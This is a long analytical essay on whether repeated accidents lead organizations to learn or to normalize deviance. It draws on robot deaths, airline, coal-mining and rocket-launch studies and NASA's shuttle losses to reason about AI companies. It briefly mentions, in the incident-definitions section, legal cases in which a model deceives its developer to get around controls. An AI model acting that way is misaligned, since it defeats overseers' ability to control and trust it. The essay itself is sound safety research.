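# Do Repeated AI Incidents Lead to Organizational Learning or Normalized Deviance?

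## What counts as learning and what counts as growing used to danger

Industrial robots have killed workers since at least 1979. In January of that year, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, climbed into an automated storage area to deal with a malfunction, and a one-ton robotic machine struck and killed him. In July 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan, crossed a safety barrier to check a faulty robot, which pinned him against the machine next to it and killed him. Both men had entered the working area of a machine that could still move, which raises the question of whether anyone had learned from the first death by the time of the second.

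Researchers have studied whether organizations learn from repeated incidents involving power stations, hospitals, aircraft and spacecraft, and they now ask the same about the companies that build advanced AI models. Some hold that organizations get safer as accidents accumulate. Others hold that people who live with a hazard for long enough stop seeing it as one. Still others hold that reports and investigations change little until somebody has the power to force a change. These positions are hard to compare unless "learning" is defined, because it can mean anything from filing a form to preventing a death.

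### The terms

An *incident* is an event in which a machine or AI system caused harm, or acted outside its limits in a way that could have caused harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a late safeguard, such as when a robot arm sweeps through the spot a technician left a second earlier. A *precursor* is an earlier, milder event that shares a cause with a later serious one. Many near misses never become precursors because nothing worse follows, which is partly why people find them easy to dismiss.

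Official definitions of AI incidents are narrower and do not agree with each other. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found that most of the policy definitions it compared, including the one in the European Union's AI Act, cover only harm that has already happened. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes near harm. California's SB 53 falls in between because it counts certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt. A company could therefore have many near misses in a year without having a "serious incident" under the EU definition.

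*Organizational learning* is a lasting change in an organization's equipment, rules or routines that results from experience and lowers the risk of a repeat incident. If an accident only makes one engineer more careful, this is not organizational learning, because the plant loses the benefit when that engineer changes jobs.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term *normalization of deviance* in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It describes the gradual process by which an organization comes to accept departures from its own safety standard. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, stress that this process does not require anyone to act in bad faith. Managers sincerely believe that the practice is safe because it has not yet led to disaster. The paper contrasts this with the "amoral calculator" picture,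 in which managers weigh the consequences of breaking a rule and knowingly break it.

Normalization of deviance requires a standard to depart from. Litton, which built the Ford storage system, later asserted that Ford had agreed to let no employee inside unless the lockout was on, according to a Michigan Supreme Court opinion, *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Levin, 1989). (A lockout cuts a machine's power and locks the switch so that nobody can restart it during maintenance.) If workers routinely went in with the power on, and supervisors came to see this as the normal way to do the job, that was normalization of deviance. If Williams's entry was a one-off, or if Ford had never made such a rule, it was not, however dangerous the entry was. The court did not need to decide which was true, because the dispute was about who should pay. The same question is harder to settle for AI companies.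 Barkett and colleagues point out that when a technology is young, firms write the safety standards while they deploy the product, so common practice becomes the baseline and there may be little to deviate from.

### From a report to a lower risk

"The company learned from the accident" can mean any of four things: someone reported the event, someone worked out why it happened, someone made a change, or the risk went down. Each can happen without the next. After Urada's death, Kawasaki put fences around its remaining robots at Akashi. This was a *corrective action*, a specific change in response to an incident, but it does not by itself show that the plant became safer.

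*Designing System Reforms* (Goode, Read and colleagues, 2016), a study of accidents in Australian outdoor recreation, describes a similar chain of reporting, analysis, decision, implementation and follow-up, in which a failure at any link spoils the result. It found that most research has gone into how to investigate accidents, and much less into how to get from a list of causes to a remedy. It also reports a common worry in the field that there is little evidence of organizations using incident data to prevent further incidents.

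Health care shows how a system can do well at the early steps of learning but stall there. English hospitals have long had formal reporting and investigation, but *Closing investigations*, a 2025 study of national policy, found that rigid deadlines can push staff to finish an investigation at the expense of learning from it. In *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care*, staff had plenty of data but too little time to use it, and one interviewee described the process as having become "a bit more of a tick box exercise".

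Good figures on the third step are scarce because companies rarely publish the follow-up actions they plan after incidents. Wikimedia, the organization that runs Wikipedia, does publish them. In *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution*, Pope and Sillito (2026) examined 477 of its incident reports from 2015 to 2024, which contained 1,362 proposed actions. About 30% of those actions linked to no task or code change. By spring 2025, engineers had completed 72.6% of the tasks they did open for these actions, compared with 61.6% of a sample of ordinary tasks, though Pope and Sillito attribute most of that gap to duplicate and invalid entries among the ordinary tasks. The median time to close was 68 days for post-incident tasks and 29 for ordinary ones, and a quarter of the post-incident tasks took 447 days or more. These figures exclude tasks that are still open, so the real delays are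 longer. The priority that engineers gave a task had no measurable relation to how long it stayed open.

That is a respectable record for an organization that works in public view, but Pope and Sillito measured only whether people did the work. A completed task might prevent the next outage or fix a detail that was never going to matter again.

### Signs that tell the two apart

Learning and normalization can look identical from outside for years, because in both cases the organization holds meetings, writes reports and mostly avoids disaster. But they lead to different expectations about what happens next.

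| What to look at | Learning | Normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per unit of exposure | Fall and stay down | Hold level or rise, sometimes after a long quiet spell |
| The same accident pattern | Stops recurring; later accidents have other causes | Comes back with small variations |
| Rules after an event | Tighten when new safety information arrives | Loosen after uneventful periods or under competition |
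| Other firms | Change their equipment before an accident of their own | Wait for their own accident |

None of these is decisive alone. The death rate matters most, but it changes late. The absence of accidents encourages normalization, so an organization can drift for a long time with a perfect record. Even 1,000 independent runs of a system without an accident are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about three accidents per 1,000 runs.

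Recurrence is faster to observe. An *accident pattern* is the sequence of conditions and actions that leads to a given kind of accident, and whether two accidents share one depends on how broadly the observer describes it. The Ford and Kawasaki accidents match if the pattern is "a fault occurs, a person goes in, the machine moves". They match less well in detail, because Urada apparently restarted the robot himself by accident, while the Ford machine had never stopped. The broad description seems more useful here, since the same remedy (locking out the power before anyone enters) would have dealt with both. Near-copies are common in other industries too. *Improving Safety Performance of Construction Workers through Learning from Incidents* describes most accidents as remarkably similar to past ones. For AI, Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs, perhaps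 across thousands of deployments of one model, counts as one incident or many.

Whether a firm adds or removes safety rules can be a misleading sign of whether it is learning. It may drop a check because evidence showed it was useless, which is learning, or add one that nobody follows. Barkett and colleagues propose also looking at what triggered the change. In their view, revisions to a company's safety policy suggest learning if they follow new safety information, and normalization if they follow competitive events, such as a rival's release. They offer this as a partial test and concede that the present evidence on AI companies fits both readings. The test is still useful because policies and product launches are dated, so the order of events can be checked.

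Urada's death, two and a half years after Williams's, does not show that Kawasaki had grown used to danger, because Kawasaki may never have heard of the earlier accident at another firm in Michigan. Better information would help a firm that did not know about an earlier accident, but it is not enough for one that knew and carried on.

### Reading the numbers

Counts of accidents say little until someone divides them by the amount of activity that could have produced them:

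rate = events / exposure

*Exposure* here means robots in use, miles driven, or agent runs (separate tasks that an AI system carries out on its own). If the number of robots grows tenfold while yearly deaths double, deaths per robot fall by four fifths even though the total has risen. Growth on that scale is realistic. *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* puts the number of robots in Japan in the early 1980s at more than 90,000; around 2021, according to industry figures in *OUTPUT*, a paper on robots in the arts, between 2.5 and 3.5 million were at work worldwide. Total deaths can also fall without the work becoming safer for each worker. Deaths in US agriculture fell from around 1,000 a year in the early 1990s to under 600 in 2019, mainly because there were fewer farm workers, and the review *REDECA* describes the fatality rate over that period as stagnant.

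The hard part of calculating a death rate is choosing what to divide by. If robots mostly kill people who go in to repair them, deaths should ideally be divided by the hours people spend within reach of the arm. Analysts usually have the number of robots instead, which is a rough substitute. More reliable robots need fewer repair visits, so deaths per robot could fall even if each visit is no safer.

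Better detection can also mislead, because an organization that watches more closely finds more incidents and can look more dangerous than a careless one. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, notes that some carmakers send it fuller crash data, and sooner, because their cars transmit it automatically. Other makers of driver-assistance systems may not learn of a relevant crash unless the owner contacts them. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* recounts that Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks later, and of another when federal investigators contacted it after a month. Counts can also fall because reporting rules change. A 2026 NHTSA notice describes a new property-damage threshold for less severe crashes of automated vehicles, and such a threshold removes minor collisions from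 the figures without preventing any. AI companies face the same detection problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, so a company that improved its monitors would log more incidents even if its models behaved the same. One partial safeguard is to compare minor reports with an outcome that is hard to miss, such as deaths. If minor reports rise while deaths per unit of exposure hold steady, better detection is the likelier explanation.

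Regression to the mean is a subtler problem. An unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even if nobody does anything, because part of what made it bad was chance. South Korea recorded 369 robot accidents with injuries from 2009 to 2019, with yearly totals ranging from 27 to 49, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*. If accidents happened independently at a constant average of about 34 a year, most yearly totals would fall between roughly 22 and 45 by chance alone. Suppose a ministry issues a warning after a year with 49 accidents, and the next year has 35. The warning appears to have worked, but 35 is about what the ministry should have expected without it. Because authorities tend to act after the worst years, regression to the mean makes nearly every intervention look more effective than it was. Evaluators can address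 this by comparing several years before and after the warning, or by finding similar workplaces that the warning did not reach.

Deaths are too rare for one year without any to show that safety has improved. In their essay *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023), Schneier and Ottenheimer give 41 recorded US deaths from workplace robots between 1992 and 2017, or about 1.6 a year. If the risk stayed constant at that rate, roughly one year in five would still pass without a death.

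### Why robots, and where the comparison is weak

Even so, robot deaths are among the better evidence available. The records go back more than four decades, long enough to see whether a warning in one decade made any difference in the next. A death is also harder to overlook or redefine than a software fault, although Schneier and Ottenheimer call the American total a likely underestimate. The same kinds of accidents also recur. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) analyzed Japanese workplace accidents and found that the most common cause was people entering a robot's working area for maintenance and inspection. In the Associated Press report *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*, a Labor Ministry official counted ten deaths in nine years, some of them during repairs. Because the pattern is so stable, researchers can ask whether firms that had every chance to know about a hazard removed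 it.

AI companies replace or retrain their models every few months, and a correction that worked on one model may not carry over to its successor. A factory robot, by contrast, repeats fixed motions, so a fence that protects people from it this year will do so next year. Barkett and colleagues add that an engineer can measure the wear on a seal, while it is often unclear whether an odd output from an AI system is a warning or ordinary behaviour. They also credit AI developers with employing large safety teams and discussing these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did before their disasters.

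The robot record is therefore stronger evidence if it shows that firms failed to learn than if it shows that they learned. Robots are the easier case because the hazard stays the same and the remedy is old and well understood. If firms keep repeating the same accident under those conditions, it would be optimistic to expect AI companies to do better with a hazard that changes as they work on it. If firms did learn, that would show only that organizations can apply a lesson that stays true for long enough. The main reason to doubt the inference from robots to AI is that AI companies can make repairs faster. Firms have to install fences one plant at a time, whereas a company that hosts its own model can change every copy in a day, although a fault in the change will reach every copy just as fast.

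## The case that organizations learn from repeated accidents

People who expect organizations to learn argue that each accident makes the next one less likely. They reason that managers learn from a death what they cannot learn from years of safe operation, that their way of working can kill someone. The managers then look for the cause and change the equipment or the routine, and the risk falls. Researchers have tested this idea on airlines, railroads, coal mines and rocket launches, all of which have decades of accident records. They mostly found that accidents make organizations safer, although some of the lessons faded within a few years and one of the standard statistical methods turned out to be unreliable.

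### From an accident to a new routine

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes two ways experience changes what an organization does. In trial and error, people use a routine more after it meets its target and less after it fails. In search, the organization looks for a better routine among the alternatives. A fatal accident can start both. If a worker dies clearing a jam with the power on, the plant has a reason to stop clearing jams that way and to find out how other plants do it. But trial and error can also reinforce the bad routine, which looks better each time somebody clears a jam safely with the power on.

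NASA's response to two similar faults seems to have depended on their outcomes. In 2002 foam insulation broke off during the launch of the space shuttle *Atlantis* and damaged a booster rocket. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. A few months later foam broke off during the launch of *Columbia*, and NASA lost the shuttle and its crew of seven. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports that investigators then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Vinit Desai, a management researcher who has studied launch failures, argues in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) that failure makes a company search for solutions and makes its executives more open-minded. The episode supports that claim, but it also suggests that organizations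 may not start searching until a failure is disastrous.

### The learning curve

The mathematical form of this view comes from manufacturing, where the cost of each unit tends to fall as a factory's total output grows. If accidents behave the same way, then

rate = a × E^(−b)

where E is accumulated experience, a is the accident rate when E equals 1, and b measures how fast the organization learns. If b is 0.3, each doubling of experience multiplies the rate by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, so the rate falls by 19%. If b is zero the organization learns nothing, and if b is negative it becomes more dangerous with experience. Improvement slows down over time because each doubling takes twice as much experience as the one before.

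"Experience" can mean several things, so researchers split it up:

rate = a × S^(−b₁) × F^(−b₂) × O^(−b₃)

Here S counts the organization's own successes, F its own failures and O the failures of other firms. Suppose a firm has 10 accidents per million jobs, and take invented values of 0.05 for b₁, 0.3 for b₂ and 0.1 for b₃. If the firm's own failures double from two to four and nothing else changes, its accident rate falls to 8.1. If its successes double instead, the rate falls to 9.7, and if other firms' failures double, it falls to 9.3. The learning view holds only if b₂ is clearly above zero. For firms that have not yet had an accident, b₃ must be above zero too.

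Organizations can also forget lessons, so researchers give older events less weight. F then shrinks when a firm goes several years without an accident, and the predicted rate rises again. Not all published studies use exactly this curve. For example, *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) subtracts a fixed amount from the rate for each past accident.

### Learning from one's own accidents

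Accident rates at US airlines fell over the long run, a pattern consistent with a learning curve. Between 1957–60 and 1981–86, American Airlines' rate fell from 24.8 to 3.8 accidents per million departures, and Alaska Airlines' fell from 95.5 to 3.3. But aircraft, weather forecasting and regulation all improved over those decades, so the trend alone cannot show that organizations learned from accidents.

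Haunschild and Sullivan therefore asked the narrower question of whether an airline's recent accidents and incidents predicted its later rate. Their data covered the 310 commercial airlines that operated in the United States between 1983 and 1997, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents in total. They controlled for the airline's size, age and profits, the severity of its past events, and the total experience of the industry. They gave full weight to events from the previous year, two-thirds weight to events from the year before that, and one-third weight to events from three years back.

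Airlines with more past events had lower rates afterwards, but the effect was small. Each additional past event was associated with about 0.04 fewer later events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4. The variety of causes mattered much more. Two coders sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error and birds, and the researchers measured variety with the index −Σ p ln p, where p is each category's share. An airline whose four accidents all had the same single cause scores 0, and one whose four accidents had four different causes scores 1.39. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, or about 40% of the average. When the model included this measure, the number of past events no longer had a statistically significant effect.

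Haunschild and Sullivan interviewed an airline executive who gave an example of how variety in accidents might help an organization learn. The airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, and both engines lost their oil in flight. Because the accidents were so different, the airline looked for a deeper cause instead of just blaming the pilot and the mechanics, and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had made everybody hurry.

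Airlines learned much less from repetitions of the same cause. In the full sample, airlines that had made more errors of a given type did not later make fewer of that type. Past errors helped only when the accidents had a single cause. Accidents that repeated the same combination of two or three causes did not become rarer. Haunschild and Sullivan do not think the single-cause result is regression to the mean, because chance should have produced the same pattern for accidents with several causes. Their argument is fair, but it applies only to the single-cause result.

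The effect of accident variety is hard to separate from the effect of the number of accidents, because airlines with more varied accidents also tended to have had more of them (the correlation is 0.82). Variety also had no measurable effect at the large major carriers. It helped smaller and more specialized airlines, especially those with few types of aircraft.

Rocket launches fail far more often than flights, so they offer more failures to study. Desai and Peter Madsen examined more than 4,600 orbital launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Using logistic regression, they found that organizations that had failed before were less likely to have a launch fail than organizations that had not, according to strategy+business's summary of the study. They found little significant learning from success, but accept that it may happen in other industries.

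A statistical problem makes some of these results less trustworthy. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) generated random histories in which the chance of failure stayed at 1%, so no learning took place. They ran the standard regression, which predicts each outcome from the running totals of earlier successes and failures. The regression showed statistically significant "learning" from failure in most of 1,000 simulated histories.

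Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Among the attempts an organization makes after its second failure, up to and including its third, only the last fails, so the failure always comes after the largest number of successes in that group. The regression therefore links past successes to higher risk, and past failures get a protective coefficient that offsets this. Running totals also drift in a way that makes ordinary significance tests produce too many false positives.

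Bennett and Snyder then ran the standard regression on US liver transplants, counting a transplant as a failure if the patient died within a day. It showed strong learning from failure, but the effect was only about half as large as in data where they had assigned the deaths at random. They also tested whether a death in one operation lowered the risk in the next one at the same hospital. The risk was about 0.7 percentage points higher after a death, against a base rate of just over 1%. Earlier deaths made no clear difference.

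Bennett and Snyder name the airline, railroad and launch studies as examples of similar designs, but they do not claim to have refuted them. The launch study seems the most vulnerable to their criticism because it used running totals of both successes and failures. The airline study counted only the last three years of accidents, which is close to the remedy they recommend. That makes its evidence safer, but the number of accidents alone also mattered least in that study.

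### How long the lesson lasts

*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) examined fatal accidents in US coal mining from 1983 to 2006. The data covered 938 fatal accidents and 20,864 mines, according to Brigham Young University, where Madsen taught. A fatal accident cut the likelihood of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident cut the likelihood of a fatal one by 7% for a year and had no effect after that.

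The 85% figure is less precise than it seems because it depends on a small number of accidents that did not happen. Madsen notes that an average mine would have a fatal accident only once in 250 years. At that rate, 938 accidents would be followed by only seven or eight repeats at the same mines within two years, even if nobody learned anything. Mines that have had a fatal accident are probably larger or more dangerous than average, so the true number would be higher, but still small.

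A drop of this kind also may not be learning. Madsen could not tell from his data what the mines had changed, but he suspects that a death reminds miners to pay more attention to existing safety procedures. If so, the miners became more careful but the mine itself did not change. Madsen points out that 37% of the industry's workers leave their jobs each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of the people working at the mine at the time of the accident would still be there five years later.

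Launch organizations appear to remember for longer. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, these organizations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. At those rates, half of the knowledge would be gone after about six years for a failure and about eight months for a success. The researchers suggest that organizations remember failures longer because they document the causes and assign responsibility for fixing them.

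Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, describe organizations as swinging between the two, with serious errors playing a part in both. A company that has the same accident every eight years may never have learned anything, or it may have learned the lesson each time and then forgotten it. A company that never learned needs better investigations, while one that forgets needs to build the lesson into something that remains when staff leave, such as a gate that cuts the power when someone opens it.

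Researchers who hold the learning view treat forgetting as a problem organizations can fix. Madsen recommends that mines study their minor accidents more closely, since these happen often enough to keep people attentive, and that investigators focus on what happened rather than whom to punish. Both recommendations have less support than his main findings, because he did not compare mines that followed such practices with mines that did not.

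### Learning from other firms' accidents

Most organizations never have a fatal accident, so much of their learning has to come from accidents elsewhere. Anne Miner and colleagues reviewed about 50 failures and near-failures in 33 industry histories and found that firms sometimes learn from the failures of others, and that failures can also change the practices of an entire industry (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Study businesses can benefit from failure*, 2000).

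The effect on any one firm is usually small. In Madsen's data, a fatal accident at one coal mine lowered the likelihood of a fatal accident at any other US mine by about 2.5 to 3%. The effect grew stronger three or four years later, probably because regulation tightened, and then tapered off.

Larger disasters have larger effects nearby. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, found that accident rates at mines in the same state fell by between 18% and 80% in the second year after a disaster, defined as an accident that killed at least five people. Regression to the mean cannot easily explain this, because a disaster at one mine does not imply that its neighbours have just had an unlucky year. Productivity also fell by 11%, and the paper estimates that the lost output was worth about two and a half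 times as much as the added safety. It is unclear whether the mines learned anything, since stricter inspectors could have produced the same result.

Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, studied the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate moved away from the level it aspired to, it benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. Baum and Dahlin argue that a company close to its target makes small adjustments to what it already does, while one far from its target searches more widely for solutions.

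Dahlin and Baum later returned to the railroad industry, and their conclusion limits the learning view. In *My Accident or Yours?* (2025), they found that railroads learned more from other railroads' accidents than from their own, but did so through outside bodies that analysed the accidents, issued recommendations and imposed rules. They conclude that failures are "too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own". Madsen and Desai (2018), in *No Firm Is an Island*, likewise argue that, after a serious failure, outside bodies draw their own lessons and press organizations across the industry to act on them.

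Outside bodies can identify a lesson without getting anyone to apply it. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025), reporters at the Howard Center, traced US rail safety reforms that investigators had recommended repeatedly after major accidents, in some cases for decades. They describe a cycle in which industry opposes reform, government fails to act, and another accident follows. Because they chose reforms that investigators had recommended more than once, their work doesn't measure how often recommendations fail. It does show that some known hazards can remain for decades even if railroads learn from each other overall.

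After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them. Haunschild and Sullivan cite this as evidence that airlines flying under similar rules still differ in how much they learn. In their data, airlines with mixed fleets became safer as the industry gained experience, while airlines with few aircraft types did not. They measured industry experience by the total miles all airlines had flown. They acknowledge that this total rises every year, so it also reflects better technology and stricter regulation.

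### Which firms and industries the data cover

These studies come from industries where accidents are unusually visible. US airlines must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them and publishes its findings. Coal mines report to a separate federal agency, and rocket explosions are hard to hide. Haunschild and Sullivan accept that aviation may have features that help airlines learn and that other industries lack. The results therefore show what organizations can do with good information and strong outside investigators, and organizations without these probably learn less from their accidents.

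Even in aviation, a change in reporting could be mistaken for learning. Haunschild and Sullivan reply that airlines can hardly hide accidents, and that the overall pattern was similar when they analysed accidents and lesser incidents separately. They concede that recorded pilot errors may have declined only because investigators became less inclined to blame pilots. But such changes could explain their main result only if investigators tended to record more varied causes for airlines that were about to become safer, which seems unlikely.

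Another objection is that the worst firms disappear. If airlines with many accidents go bankrupt, the average airline becomes safer even if no airline has improved. Haunschild and Sullivan did not restrict their sample to survivors, and their results held when they compared each airline with its own record at other times, so permanent differences between safe and unsafe airlines alone cannot explain the results. This does not fully answer the objection, because an airline that was getting worse may have closed before its later accidents could enter the data.

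### What the learning view predicts for robot deaths

If factories respond to deaths as coal mines do, a plant where a robot kills a worker in the way Williams and Urada were killed should be much safer for about two years. A second death of the same kind at that plant within those two years would be strong evidence against the learning view. After about five years the danger should return, unless the plant has changed its equipment or rules in ways that new employees cannot easily undo.

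Such plants are a tiny minority. With only about 1.6 recorded robot deaths a year in the United States, almost every factory has to learn from deaths elsewhere, and the mining results suggest that factories learn very little from each one. As a rough illustration, suppose that every robot death lowers the risk at all other plants by 3% for five years. At any time, about eight deaths would be recent enough to count, and together they would lower the risk by about 22%. The risk would then stay at that level, because each new death would only replace an older one whose effect had ended. On these assumptions, a flat death rate per robot would not prove that factories had learned nothing. For the rate to keep falling, factories would need something that lasts longer than memory, such as better machines or binding rules.

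The similarity of the deaths also matters. If each has a single cause, such as a missing lockout, the airline results suggest that repetition should help. They give little reason to expect improvement from repetition alone if each death combines a missing lockout with a faulty sensor and pressure to restart the line. Firms can then treat each death as one worker's mistake, a response that Haunschild and Sullivan think varied accidents help to prevent.

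Learning should also change the causes of fatal accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan found that the causes of airline accidents became more varied between 1983 and 1997. They suggest that airlines may have already fixed the simple problems, but also that aircraft and rules may have become more complicated, or that investigators may have started to look for more causes. If factories learned in the same way, deaths with simple causes should have become rare first, leaving those caused by unusual combinations of faults. The learning view would be hard to defend if workers in the 2020s were still dying as Williams and Urada did, at firms that knew about earlier cases.

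## The case that organizations come to accept warning signs

People who expect organizations to grow used to danger worry most about the periods between accidents. Each time a known fault does no harm, it looks less dangerous, and people accept slightly more of it the next time. They may be following every rule, so nobody has an obvious reason to stop. The idea comes from research on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

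### How damaged seals became normal

The shuttle took off with two booster rockets built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments. Each joint had a second ring as a backup. The design did not allow for hot gas damaging the rings, but engineers found erosion on rings from early flights. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes how she reconstructed NASA's response from more than 122,000 pages of the agency's documents. She found a sequence of five steps that repeated from launch to launch:

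1. Engineers found damage after a flight, which was a sign of possible danger.
2. NASA officially acknowledged the danger.
3. Engineers analysed the damage.
4. NASA officially accepted the remaining risk.
5. The shuttle flew again and came back safely.

The first analysis set a numerical limit on acceptable erosion, and the safe return made that limit a precedent. When engineers later found worse damage, they compared it with what NASA had already accepted instead of with the original design. The limit rose in small steps, so no single decision looked like a large change.

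The damage did not seem urgent for several reasons. After a flight with erosion, engineers would make a repair, and several flights without damage would follow, which suggested that the repair had worked. Some damage came from conditions that seemed unlikely to recur. Once erosion became frequent, engineers expected it and no longer worried about new cases.

The most important warning came in January 1985, when a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights. Hot gas eroded a primary ring and reached the backup. Engineers realized they needed data on how cold affected the rings, but the work had low priority because the backup ring was undamaged and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida. The cold returned a year later, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, asked NASA to delay *Challenger*'s launch. By then NASA had found erosion of the primary rings on 14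 of 24 missions, according to *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023). The forecast was about −1°C, and the engineers had too little data to show whether the rings would work below 12°C. In earlier analyses they had judged the erosion an acceptable risk, and NASA's managers held them to that judgment.

### Following the rules or gambling

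The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident described managers who knowingly took a chance and broke internal rules to launch on time. One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, said that NASA was playing Russian roulette, because it kept flying despite O-ring erosion after the previous flight had survived it.

Vaughan began with a similar suspicion, since she was looking for an example of organizational misconduct. She picked the three most controversial alleged violations and found, more than a year into the project, that NASA's rules allowed all three. For example, after serious O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters. The manager responsible waived it before every remaining flight, and members of the commission thought he had ignored it. But at NASA a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed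 document that allowed an exception after that review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, appeared in the charts for other shuttle parts too, because NASA required engineers to judge whether the risks they could not remove were acceptable.

NASA followed its procedures for approving a launch but departed from its design, which ruled out this kind of damage. Those procedures were not necessarily adequate, since a launch constraint has no effect if managers waive it before every flight. Interviews after a disaster are also weak evidence of what people believed before it, because those involved have reason to present their decisions as proper. Vaughan's argument is more convincing where it relies on documents from before the accident.

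The two explanations call for different remedies. If managers had gambled, NASA could have made the shuttle safer by replacing them. But if they believed it was safe to fly, their successors would have inherited the same limits and reassuring flight history.

### Columbia as a test of whether NASA had learned

NASA replaced the managers responsible, who moved to other jobs or retired early, and made many other changes. Vaughan reports in *System Effects* that the agency reviewed every problem on its list of critical parts, set up records to track faults over time, and let engineers take part in the whole review before each launch. Even so, NASA lost *Columbia* in February 2003 after a foam strike punctured the shuttle's wing.

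The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the Challenger and Columbia accidents and finds that NASA had come to accept O-ring erosion and foam strikes in much the same way.

| | *Challenger* | *Columbia* |
|---|---|---|
| Known fault | Hot gas eroded the O-rings | Foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle |
| Late warning | January 1985: gas reached a backup ring | October 2002: a large piece of foam damaged a booster |
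| Official response | NASA closed the problem in its tracking system a month before the launch | NASA gave the strike a lower status than earlier ones and postponed the deadline for a fix until after *Columbia*'s flight |
| What engineers asked for | A delay until the weather was warmer | Images of the shuttle in orbit |
| What managers asked of them | Proof that cold made the launch unsafe | Proof of a "mandatory need" for the images |

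In both cases, managers reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that it was unsafe to fly, rather than that it was safe. This was especially hard for the *Columbia* engineers, who needed the images to prove that the damage was dangerous.

One reform after *Challenger* may have made the foam easier to ignore. NASA had started to separate unfamiliar faults from familiar ones, which it called "in-family", so that the unfamiliar ones would get more attention. Foam strikes were classed as in-family, so they got less. The reforms also reassured people. Even after the *Columbia* accident, many at NASA believed the agency had changed too much since *Challenger* for the two accidents to have anything in common.

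NASA never fully carried out some of the recommended reforms. The commission wanted a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and local safety offices still got their money from the activities they were supposed to check. NASA made other reforms but lost them as budget cuts reduced the safety staff and it handed more of the work to contractors. It therefore seems to have forgotten some lessons and never adopted others. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that the energy NASA put into safety after *Columbia* would also "inevitably dissipate over time".

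Vaughan joined the board's staff and largely wrote the chapter that makes the comparison, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). The comparison is therefore weaker support for her theory than an independent finding would be, although the facts in the table do not depend on the theory.

It is also unclear how much the reforms achieved before 2003. NASA lost one of its first 25 shuttle flights and one of the next 88. Flying may have become safer, but two losses are too few to tell. Vaughan herself cautions that after a second disaster people overlook the mistakes the reforms prevented.

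### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from Vaughan's work and later research. The first is production pressure. The drawbacks of a delay are immediate and visible, while the benefits are uncertain, so people who want to wait have to justify themselves. At NASA, cost also affected which faults got attention. A booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on parachute problems than on the O-rings, because boosters were expensive to replace and sank if their parachutes failed.

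The second mechanism is false reassurance from past success. A safe flight is some evidence of safety, though weaker than it feels, so Barkett and colleagues go too far when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. *Challenger* was the 25th shuttle launch. If every flight had the same risk, the 24 safe flights before it would rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only a risk above about 12% per flight. The 87 safe missions between the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents would rule out only a risk above about 3.4%. These limits apply only to similar conditions, and no earlier shuttle had launched in weather as cold as *Challenger*'s.

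*Structural secrecy* is Vaughan's term for the way an organization's structure hides the seriousness of a problem even if nobody conceals anything. Before each launch, NASA engineers argued for a day or more over thick packets of charts. The top review received two pages and spent ten minutes on them, and the contradictory data had been left out. Senior managers knew that the O-rings eroded, but not how uncertain the case for flying was. Barkett and colleagues see something similar in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators had got used to handling small faults informally, so people who could have acted on those faults did not hear about them.

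The fourth mechanism is the weakening of independent oversight. NASA's outside safety panel inspected only occasionally and heard about a fault only if the agency's own engineers considered it serious. Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX safety analysis that the federal regulator was supposed to oversee.

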